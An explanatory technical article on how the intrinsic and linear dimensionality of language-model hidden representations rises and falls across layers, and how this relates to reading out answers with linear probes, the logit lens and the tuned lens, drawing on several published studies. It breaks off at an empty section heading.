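# How the dimensionality of language-model representations rises and falls across layers, and how this relates to reading out the answer

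## How dimension and readout are measured in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. The text passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models, and at every layer the network holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Researchers call these vectors the model's internal representations. In a mid-sized model each vector has several thousand entries, but the vectors that real text produces lie near shapes with far fewer dimensions, and the number of dimensions changes from layer to layer.

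Several groups have measured how the dimension of a model's representations changes across layers, and they find that it is low in the early layers, higher in the middle, and lower again towards the output. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, described the high-dimensional middle phase in five models. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found the rise and fall across 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, and they interpret the late fall as the model's convergence on its decision. If that interpretation is right, measuring dimension would show roughly where in the network the answer forms, even without knowing what the answer is.

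Testing how dimension relates to readout requires measuring both at each layer. Dimension is measured on the layer's representations, and readout is whether a simple linear map can recover the answer from them. There are several ways to measure each, and they can give different results for the same vectors.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, over 250,000 in the multilingual model BLOOM). An embedding table turns each token into a vector of fixed width $D$. The vectors then pass through layers that each contain an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately.

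Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer contributes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there until some later layer cancels it.

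After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a score, or logit, for each token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Every layer adds to the same stream, so the stream has the same width at every depth. In all five models that Cheng and colleagues studied, it has 4,096 entries at each of the 32 layers. This constant width makes it fair to compare layers. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, the width varies between layers, so a drop in measured dimension might only reflect a narrower layer. Joshi and colleagues point out that transformers remove this complication. If the dimension falls from 20 to 10 between two layers of a language model, the fall must come from how the points are arranged. Every measure described below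 depends on ratios and is unaffected by a uniform change of scale, so it does not matter if the vectors grow longer with depth. Rotating the whole space does not change the measures either. This is useful because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the stream together with every matrix that touches it and leave the model's behaviour unaltered.

Although the layers have equal width, a given direction can have different meanings at layer 10 and layer 30. This doesn't affect measurements of dimension, but it makes readout much harder.

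Studies also differ in which activations they measure within a layer. Cheng and colleagues measure the residual stream after each layer's attention and MLP updates. Joshi and colleagues measure this too, but they also separately measure the MLP's output before the model adds it to the stream. That output is a single update, and its dimension can change sharply while the dimension of the stream, which accumulates all the updates, barely changes.

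### Two clouds of points

Dimension is a property of a set of points, so researchers have to choose which vectors to collect. Most studies of intrinsic dimension use one vector per prompt. For example, Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text corpora, split them into groups of 10,000, and kept only the vector at each sequence's final position. Each group gives 10,000 points in 4,096-dimensional space at each layer.

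The analysis uses the last token's representation for two reasons. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position's vector can carry information about the whole sequence. The model also predicts the next token from this position, and in a multiple-choice prompt that token should be the letter of the answer.

Before the first attention sublayer, the last-token vector depends only on the last token and its position. If multiple-choice prompts all have the same length and end in the same token, their last-token vectors are identical at this stage, and any spread in later layers comes from what attention has brought in from earlier in the prompt.

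The other cloud consists of all the token vectors of a single prompt at one layer. A prompt of 200 tokens gives 200 points, whose spread reflects how much the positions within one text differ, while the spread of the prompt-level cloud reflects how much many texts differ. The two spreads need not rise and fall together, because a layer could push all the tokens of each prompt towards a shared direction while moving different prompts further apart. Any $N$ points lie in a flat space of at most $N-1$ dimensions, so 200 tokens can vary along at most 199 linear dimensions, however wide the stream.

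### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a cloud of points is, informally, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. Points along a tangled thread have an intrinsic dimension of 1, and points on a crumpled sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space.

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out a problem with this definition. A single curve can always be drawn through any finite set of points, so any dataset could pass for one-dimensional. Strictly, only the underlying shape that the points sample has a dimension, and an estimator has to infer it using assumptions about how smooth the shape is and how evenly the points cover it.

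The usual way to estimate dimension is from how volume grows with distance. Inside a $d$-dimensional shape, the volume within distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^d$. Doubling the volume requires doubling the radius in one dimension, but increasing it by only about 7% in ten dimensions. A point's neighbours are therefore at more nearly equal distances when the dimension is high, so an estimator can infer the dimension from those distances.

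The most widely used version is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, let $r_1$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest, and $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The derivation is short:

1. Assume that the points fall at random with constant density $\rho$ around the point in question, at least out to the second neighbour. Let $v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d$ be the volume of the ball reaching to the first neighbour, and $v_2 = \omega_d(r_2^d - r_1^d)$ the volume of the shell between the first and the second, with $\omega_d$ the volume of the unit ball.
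2. Under that assumption $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, and both follow an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. For two such variables, $P(v_2/v_1 \le t) = t/(1+t)$. The density has dropped out.
3. From the definitions, $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$. Putting $t = x^d - 1$ into the previous line gives

$$P(\mu \le x) = 1 - x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto distribution whose only unknown is the dimension. Its density is $d\,x^{-d-1}$, so for $N$ points with ratios $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$, treated as independent, the log-likelihood is $N \ln d - (d+1)\sum \ln \mu_i$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

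$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose the second neighbours of three points are 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20 times as far away as their first neighbours. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.0488, 0.0953 and 0.1823, which sum to 0.3264, so the estimated dimension is $3/0.3264 \approx 9.2$. Three points are too few for a reliable estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that the unbiased form has $N-1$ in the numerator, which lowers the estimate here to 6.1. With 10,000 prompts the correction is negligible and the statistical error is about 1% of the estimate, provided the assumptions hold.

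Facco and colleagues estimated $d$ with a linear fit instead of the likelihood formula. Taking logarithms of the distribution gives $-\ln(1-F(\mu)) = d \ln \mu$, so they sorted the observed ratios, plotted the left side against $\ln\mu$, and fitted a straight line through the origin, whose slope is $d$. They left the 10% of points with the largest ratios out of the fit. This made no difference on a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space), where the method gave 2.01, but on a heavy-tailed 20-dimensional dataset the full fit gave 6.05 and the trimmed fit 22.16. TwoNN is still used for neural networks, for instance in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026).

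TwoNN is a special case of an older idea. Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004 a maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) that uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the first $k$ neighbours of a point $x$:

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

The estimated dimension is the inverse of the mean log ratio. The inverse is needed because the mean log ratio falls as the dimension rises. Joshi and colleagues print the formula without the inverse, which must be a slip, since they treat the result as a dimension. Binnie and colleagues and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) give the inverted form.

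This estimate is local, with one number per point. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) uses it because it studies individual data points. A single estimate for the whole layer requires averaging the local ones, and the result depends on the kind of average. Levina and Bickel took the arithmetic mean. MacKay and Ghahramani later argued that combining the likelihoods properly leads to the harmonic mean, and Binnie and colleagues report that this is a clear improvement when $k$ is small. For the three ratios used earlier, the local estimates with $k=2$ are 20.5, 10.5 and 5.5. Their arithmetic mean is 12.2, and their harmonic mean is 9.2, which equals the TwoNN value.

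All of these estimators depend on scale. At very short distances, noise spreads the points in every direction and raises the estimate. At long distances, curvature and uneven density distort it. Denti and colleagues demonstrated the effect of noise with 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, adding a little noise to each coordinate. They generated each point from one random number, so the true dimension is 1. TwoNN estimated 2.99 because the two nearest neighbours of most points lay within the range of the noise.

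Facco and colleagues' remedy was to throw away points at random, which pushes the remaining neighbours further apart, and to look for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate holds steady. GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), which Denti and colleagues introduced, keeps all the points and moves to more distant neighbours instead. It takes the ratio of the distance to neighbour $n_2$ over the distance to neighbour $n_1$, in practice usually $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$, which under the same assumptions has density

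$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}},$$

with $B$ the beta function. At $k=1$ this is the TwoNN distribution again. For larger $k$ no closed formula for $\hat d$ exists, but the log-likelihood has a single maximum that a computer finds in a fraction of a second. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared the two remedies on a noisy spiral in the plane. With the thinning method, two dimensions remained the likelier verdict even when neighbours were about four noise widths apart; with GRIDE, the correct verdict of one became the likelier at about three.

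To choose $k$, one runs GRIDE at $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, and looks for a plateau in the estimated dimension. Cheng and colleagues did this for each combination of model, corpus and layer, and picked $k$ by eye, which leaves some room for judgement. A plateau shows only that the estimate is stable. A later section discusses whether the estimate is close to the true dimension at the sample sizes these studies can use.

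### Linear dimension

Linear measures instead estimate how many straight directions are needed to account for the spread of the cloud. They start from the covariance matrix of the points, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along successive perpendicular axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these axes.

The simplest count is the number of leading axes needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses 99%. The result can depend heavily on the share chosen. With eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the axes carry 67%, 17% and 17% of the variance, so a share of 80% gives a dimension of 2 and 99% gives 3.

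The participation ratio avoids the cut-off:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $m$ when $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, it is $36/18 = 2$, which is less than 3 because the variance is spread unequally across the three directions.

Matrix-based entropy works in the same spirit, and studies generally apply it to the token cloud of one prompt. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix, take its singular values $\sigma_i$, and turn their squares into shares $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$. The entropy is

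$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy is zero when a single direction accounts for everything and reaches its maximum, $\ln m$, when $m$ directions have equal shares. Shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 give an entropy of 0.87, which corresponds to an effective number of directions of $e^{0.87} \approx 2.4$, close to the participation ratio of 2. The second-order version of this entropy, $-\ln\sum p_i^2$, is the logarithm of the participation ratio of the same shares. PCA subtracts the average vector first, but this definition does not. A large component common to all tokens, or one token whose vector is far longer than the others, is enough to pull the entropy towards zero. The entropy measured this way drops in the middle layers, where intrinsic dimension is typically high.

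The two families of measures give different dimensions for points spread evenly around a circle. One number, the angle, locates each point, and any small stretch of the circle is nearly straight, so TwoNN gives about 1. PCA and the participation ratio give 2 because the variance is the same along both axes of the plane. If the points cover only half the circle, the participation ratio falls to about 1.4, while PCA at 99% still gives 2 and the intrinsic dimension is still 1. The gap can be arbitrarily large. A closed curve with coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta$, up to $\cos 50\theta, \sin 50\theta$, has a linear dimension of 100 and an intrinsic dimension of 1.

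Language-model representations are much closer to this last curve than to a flat sheet. Lee and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension and PCA dimension in Pythia models of different widths, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Intrinsic dimension stayed around 10 regardless of width, while PCA dimension grew in proportion to width and reached the order of a thousand.

A variance-weighted measure such as the participation ratio can also fall far below a nearest-neighbour estimate. A cloud with a variance of 1,000 along one axis and 1 along each of twenty others has a participation ratio of 1.04. With enough points, a nearest-neighbour estimator would give something near 21, because the points in a small neighbourhood vary in all twenty-one directions. This could plausibly happen in language models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from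 Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in Pythia 12B two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. A participation ratio computed on those layers mostly reflects those two dimensions. Two studies that use different measures may therefore both be correct when one finds a peak in dimension where the other finds a dip.

### Reading the answer out of a layer

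None of the measures so far uses the answer to the prompt. If the answer is either A or B, one direction is enough to separate the two cases, and that direction may account for a tiny share of the variance. A cloud could lose half its dimensions and keep that direction, or lose it and keep most of the others. Researchers therefore have to measure readability separately to find out whether the answer becomes readable as the dimension falls.

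A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the vector $h$ at one layer and computes a score for each possible answer, $Wh + b$. For each layer, the experimenter collects vectors from prompts with known answers, fits $W$ and $b$ on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest, without changing the model. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which applied it to image classifiers and observed that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The paper attributes this trend to the last layer, where the network's output requires the classes to be linearly separable.

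A probe that succeeds on held-out prompts shows that information about the answer is linearly accessible in that layer, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be relying on something that correlates with the answer, such as the question's topic. If the probe fails, training on that amount of data did not produce a working linear map, but the layer may still contain the information in a form that is harder to extract.

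High accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence about the representation at this width, because a linear classifier in a 4,096-dimensional space can fit any labelling of 4,097 points in general position, even a random one. Testing on new prompts mostly solves this problem, but a probe can still score well by memorising words that appear in both the training and test prompts. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for this case in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word type a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the 90% is weak evidence about the representation.

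*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against using selectivity to choose probes, because maximising it simply favours probes that are bad at memorising. It argues that a more complex, more accurate probe gives a better picture of what a representation contains. That seems right if the aim is to find out whether information is present at all. The objection has less force here, because the question is whether a *linear* map is enough, so the form of the probe is part of the question.

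A control can be designed to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a given hidden state into another run of the model, called patching, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often for states early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 respectively in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

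The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final steps to it:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

As Belrose and colleagues explain, the logit lens sets all the remaining updates $F_\ell, F_{\ell+1}, \dots$ to zero and shows what the model would output if it stopped there. (Some papers leave out the normalisation. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, writes the lens as the unembedding alone.) If the right answer ranks first, the layer already holds it in the form that the output requires, which is a stronger finding than a successful probe. Ranking first among the answer options, such as A and B, is much easier than ranking first in the entire vocabulary.

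Failure of the logit lens is much harder to interpret, because the answer may be absent or may be present along a direction that the unembedding does not use. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding direction is $(0, 1)$ for answer A and $(0, -1)$ for answer B. At some middle layer, prompts whose answer is A produce the vector $(3, 0.2)$ and prompts whose answer is B produce $(-3, 0.2)$. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of −0.2 on every prompt, so it always picks A and does no better than chance if half the answers are B. A linear probe that uses the first coordinate is right every time. If a later layer simply copies the first coordinate into the second, the logit lens will give the right answer from that layer on, even though the answer was already present at the middle layer.

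The logit lens should rarely succeed at a layer where a probe fails, because apart from the normalisation, the lens is a linear map that a probe could in principle learn. When this does happen, the probe probably had too little training data.

Real models behave like the two-coordinate example. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the stream drifts steadily from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the very end, so the unembedding fits the last layer but fits earlier layers progressively worse. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, on the passage they show, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the *input* token. Even where the lens works, it is biased towards certain tokens. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average output differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure,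 the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes.

Their repair, the tuned lens, learns one correction for each layer and then applies the ordinary lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ maps the directions used at layer $\ell$ to those used at the end, and $b_\ell$ represents the average of the missing updates. Training adjusts both to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and the model's final distribution. In the example above, the trained matrix would move the first coordinate into the second. Across the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens predicted tokens better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

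The improvement may not carry over to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on language models' vectors for image patches and counted how many vectors were interpretable. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of them interpretable than the plain lens did in one model, and fewer in the other three.

A tuned lens also differs from a probe in that it learns to predict the model's final output, right or wrong, rather than labels that the experimenter supplies. When the model gets a question wrong, a good tuned lens will show the wrong answer emerging, but a probe at the same layer may well show the correct one.

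## The dimension peak in five language models

Researchers found the rise and fall in image networks before they looked for it in language models. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in about a thousand categories. They ran 500 images from each of the seven largest categories through every network and estimated the dimension of each category's cloud separately. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate climbed to between 100 and 120 at a relative depth (layer number divided by the number of layers) of 0.2 to 0.4, then fell progressively towards the output.

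The dimension fell lower in networks that classified new images more accurately. Measured on about 2,000 training images from all the categories, the dimension at the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and it correlated at 0.94 with the error rate on new images. In a randomly initialised VGG-16, the dimension stayed flat across the layers. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels. It learned its training set perfectly, but its dimension grew through the second half of the layers. So in a classifier, the late fall seems to depend on the network having found a rule that sorts the images.

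The early rise may simply reflect the early layers removing a dominant but irrelevant feature, which lets the other differences between inputs show up in the estimate. Ansuini and colleagues proposed this explanation for the digit network. When they trained it on the original images with correct labels, its dimension did not rise in the early layers. They then brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, which stretched the data along one direction and cut the dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of them correctly, but its dimension rose in the early layers before falling.

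*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studied two families of transformers that, like language models but unlike classifiers, train without labels. ESM-2 fills in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT predicts the next pixel of an image. In ESM-2, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32, depending on model size, within the first third of the layers. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and rose again at the end. In the two larger Image GPT models, the dimension peaked at 28 and 32, dipped to about 22 at 40% of the way through the network, and then rose to a second, shallower peak.

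Valeriani and colleagues looked for the layers that best represent meaning by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours at a given layer had the same label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of distantly related proteins, and the count excluded close relatives. The share of matching neighbours rose as the dimension fell from its peak, reached about 0.8 on the low plateau, and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In Image GPT, neighbours were also most likely to share an ImageNet category near the dip in dimension. The researchers concluded that these models work like autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it from the compressed version, and that the low-dimensional layers after the peak are the richest in meaning.

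### Five models and three corpora

Cheng and colleagues came to a different conclusion for language. They studied five models, OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 20-word sequences from Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile, a mixed collection on which Pythia was trained. The sequences could end mid-sentence. For OPT and Pythia, they repeated the Pile experiments with 128-token sequences and got very similar results.

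The GRIDE estimates usually levelled off around $k=32$, though for ordinary text the chosen $k$ ranged from 16 to 128 depending on the model and corpus. Halving or doubling $k$ barely changed the curves.

In all five models the intrinsic dimension was in the tens, though the stream is 4,096 entries wide. In four of them it started to rise at around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly fallen back by layer 20. In OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five also had a second peak towards the end, which was as high as the first only in OLMo. The first peak appeared at nearly the same layer on all three corpora. It was lowest on Bookcorpus, possibly because its lower-cased novels are the least like the models' training data.

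Where the peak begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. Cheng and colleagues end it at the first inflection point after the maximum, where the curve's fall begins to slow, and start it at the layer where the rising curve reaches the same height. This range can cover more than a third of the network, so it isn't very surprising when another property changes within it. OPT is a more useful test because its peak is late and narrow. If another property also changes late in OPT, it is probably related to dimension and doesn't just depend on the layer number.

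### Shuffled text and untrained models

A peak could arise from the architecture alone, or from the variety of the words in the sample. Cheng and colleagues tested the second possibility by shuffling the words of each corpus before cutting it into 20-word sequences. The shuffled sequences have the same words with the same frequencies, but no grammar or coherent meaning. Their dimension stayed low at every layer, well below the peaks for normal text, even though random strings might be expected to vary more than real sentences and so have a higher dimension.

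They chose $k$ separately for normal and shuffled text (32 and 128 for Llama on Bookcorpus, for example), so the two conditions are not perfectly comparable. But the choice of $k$ made little difference on normal text, and the gap between the conditions is large. The result suggests that much of the dimension in the middle layers comes from what the model computes about how the words fit together.

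Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, which made it possible to test whether the architecture alone produces the peak. At step 512 the dimension was low across the layers. By the end of training, at step 143,000, it had risen at every layer and the peak had become more pronounced. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the peak must come from training.

The shape of the profile is robust, but the height of the peak is harder to interpret. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) showed that the height depends strongly on the last word of each passage in the sample. They built eleven datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun. One dataset used the same noun every time, another used 10,000 different nouns, and the rest were in between. At most layers,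 the vectors for one noun in different contexts lie closer to each other than to the vectors for other nouns. If a noun has 400 passages and the estimator uses 64 neighbours, all 64 will usually come from passages ending in that noun. The estimate then describes how context changes the representation of a single word. If each noun has only ten passages, the neighbours must include other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

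The changeover begins when the number of passages per noun equals the rank of the estimator's farther neighbour. With 10,000 passages and a farther neighbour of rank 64, this happens at about 156 different nouns. Osman and colleagues found the changeover at the predicted point in all eight models they tested. The changeover can reverse which word class has the higher dimension. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one once both classes had 25 distinct words with 400 passages per word.

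Natural text probably mixes the two cases. Roughly one English word in twenty is "the", so about 500 of 10,000 random sequences would end in it, while most other words would end only a few. Comparing the height of the peak between corpora is therefore risky. This problem affects the shuffled-text control less, because random cuts through normal and shuffled text should end in the same mix of words. Osman and colleagues found the peak in the middle layers both when the neighbours shared a noun and when they did not. Near the changeover between the two cases, they also saw a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which they attribute to the estimator crossing from one case to the other.

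### How neighbourhoods change between layers

Two layers can have the same dimension and still arrange the prompts quite differently. To compare arrangements, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For two layers $A$ and $B$ and $N$ prompts, it is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij},$$

where $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of prompt $j$ when all the other prompts are sorted by their distance from prompt $i$ in layer $A$. The calculation has three steps. For each prompt, find its nearest neighbour in layer $A$. Look up that neighbour's rank in layer $B$. Then average these ranks over all prompts and multiply by $2/N$. If nearest neighbours in $A$ are also nearest neighbours in $B$, the result is close to 0. If they are scattered at random in $B$, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the result is about 1. With 10,000 prompts, a value of 0.1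 means that the nearest neighbour in $A$ has an average rank of 500 in $B$.

The measure depends on direction. Suppose points scattered over a square are projected onto one of its sides. Points that are close together in the square are still close after projection, so the imbalance from the square to the side is low. But points that are close together on the side can come from opposite ends of the square, so the imbalance from the side to the square is high. A low value from $A$ to $B$ and a high value from $B$ to $A$ therefore suggest that $A$ contains the information in $B$ and more. Because the formula uses only ranks, it works even if the two layers have different dimensions.

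The imbalance from each layer to the first layer reached a high point around the dimension peak, which means that sequences that are neighbours at the peak tend to be far apart at the input. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation, which is probably too strong. Osman and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all the nearest neighbours of their nouns ended in the same noun. At least in that setting, the last word still largely determines which sequences are neighbours.

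Cheng and colleagues also counted, for each layer, how many of the layers directly after it have an imbalance of 0.1 or less. This number dipped at the peak, so the arrangement there does not last long. They found no clear relation between the first peak and the imbalance from each layer to the last layer. That imbalance dropped quickly near the end of every model, when the sequences took up their final arrangement. So the dimension peak coincides with a move away from the input, but it is a poor indicator of how close the model is to its output.

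Different models resembled one another most at their peaks. When Cheng and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, low imbalances clustered where both layers were near their models' peaks, even for OPT, whose peak comes much later. Pythia and OPT had the highest dimensions, and their peak layers predicted the neighbourhoods of other models better than those models predicted theirs. The imbalance between Pythia and OPT was small in both directions. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also matched well, so similarity between models does not require high dimension.

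Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between representations, gave broadly the same result, but two other measures gave no interpretable pattern. One of these was neighbourhood overlap, which Valeriani and colleagues had used successfully on proteins and images.

### What probes can decode at the peak

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes at every layer to find out what the representations contain. They used five tasks from a standard set of sentence-probing tests, two of which concern the surface of the text. In one, the probe sorts sentences into five ranges of length, and in the other, it identifies which of 1,000 given words occurs in the sentence. Accuracy on length dropped sharply from the start of the dimension peak or shortly before it. In OPT, whose peak comes late, accuracy fell only when the peak began. Accuracy on word content also dropped while the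 dimension was rising, but it tended to recover after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a particular word.

The other three tasks require some grasp of grammar or meaning. The probe has to detect whether two adjacent words have been swapped, whether two clauses are in the wrong order, or whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb. Accuracy on these tasks rose through the early layers and generally levelled off within the dimension peak. It levelled off later in OPT than in the other models, consistent with OPT's later peak. In OLMo, it sometimes rose slightly higher in the late layers, around the model's second peak.

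These probes were MLPs with one hidden layer of 200 units, which can pick up patterns that no linear map could. A high score therefore does not show that a linear map could read the information out. The probes were not simply memorising, because probes trained and tested on shuffled labels scored at chance on every task.

Two other experiments in the same study did use linear classifiers, one to tell positive from negative film reviews and the other to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, since that could have changed the dimensions they wanted to compare. In all five models, accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the peak and stayed high in the layers after it. A linear classifier can therefore read out sentiment while the dimension is still high.

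Later work tested grammar and meaning with linear probes, which the original study had not done. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, trained linear probes on tasks from the same set, using six OPT and Pythia models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Probes for meaning scored highest around the layers where dimension peaked, while probes for surface features got worse with depth. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, also found that dimension peaked at roughly the layers with the best probe scores, and included three models not in the original study.

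Baroni and colleagues also used dimension itself to see at which layer a model distinguishes sentence structures. They wrote sentences that differ only in whether "and" or "that" joins their clauses. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" has two clauses side by side, while replacing "and" with "that" puts the second clause inside the first. They estimated the dimension of each set separately. The two sets started with about the same dimension and diverged shortly before or during the general dimension peak (much earlier in Qwen-2.5-14B). From the point where they diverged, the nested sentences had the higher dimension.

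Some kinds of complexity follow a different pattern. Sentences with a relative clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") are harder for people than sentences with the clause at the end. Their representations also had a higher dimension, but only up to the peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed. Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones at most depths.

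All of this is correlational, so Baroni and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time, passed the residual stream straight on to the next layer, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. For sentences joined by "and" or "that", deleting a layer within the peak was especially disruptive in four of the six models. For the other sentence types, only deleting the first or last layer was especially disruptive. The peak layers therefore seem to matter for processing nested structure, but deleting a layer removes everything it does, so the experiment can't show that the high dimension itself matters.

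Probes can decode word order, plausibility, sentiment and toxicity at or near the peak, and later layers generally add little. The peak as defined above includes the first part of the descent, so a probe that levels off "within the peak" might do so slightly after the maximum. But the rest of the descent makes hardly any difference to these tasks, so it would be wrong to claim that information in general becomes readable *because* the dimension falls. If the fall does track readout, it must be the readout of something more specific.

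### The peak and the quality of predictions

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the peak is related to how well a model predicts text. They measured prediction by surprisal, the negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower values are better. Models with a higher peak tended to have lower surprisal, but the evidence was weak (Spearman's $\rho = -0.46$, $p = 0.09$). Models whose peak began earlier also tended to have lower surprisal, and this correlation was stronger ($\rho = 0.65$, $p = 0.01$). Their explanation is that a model that analyses its input early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

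These correlations rest on 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three corpora. The points are not independent, because each model's peak starts at nearly the same layer on every corpus, so the effective sample size for the start of the peak is close to five. OPT, the only model with a late peak, may account for much of the correlation, and it also differs from the others in other ways, such as being the only one that uses absolute position embeddings. The $p$-value of 0.01 therefore probably overstates the evidence. It is plausible that good models analyse their input early, but testing this would take many more models, preferably ones that differ in little else.

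### Whether meaning appears at the peak or after it

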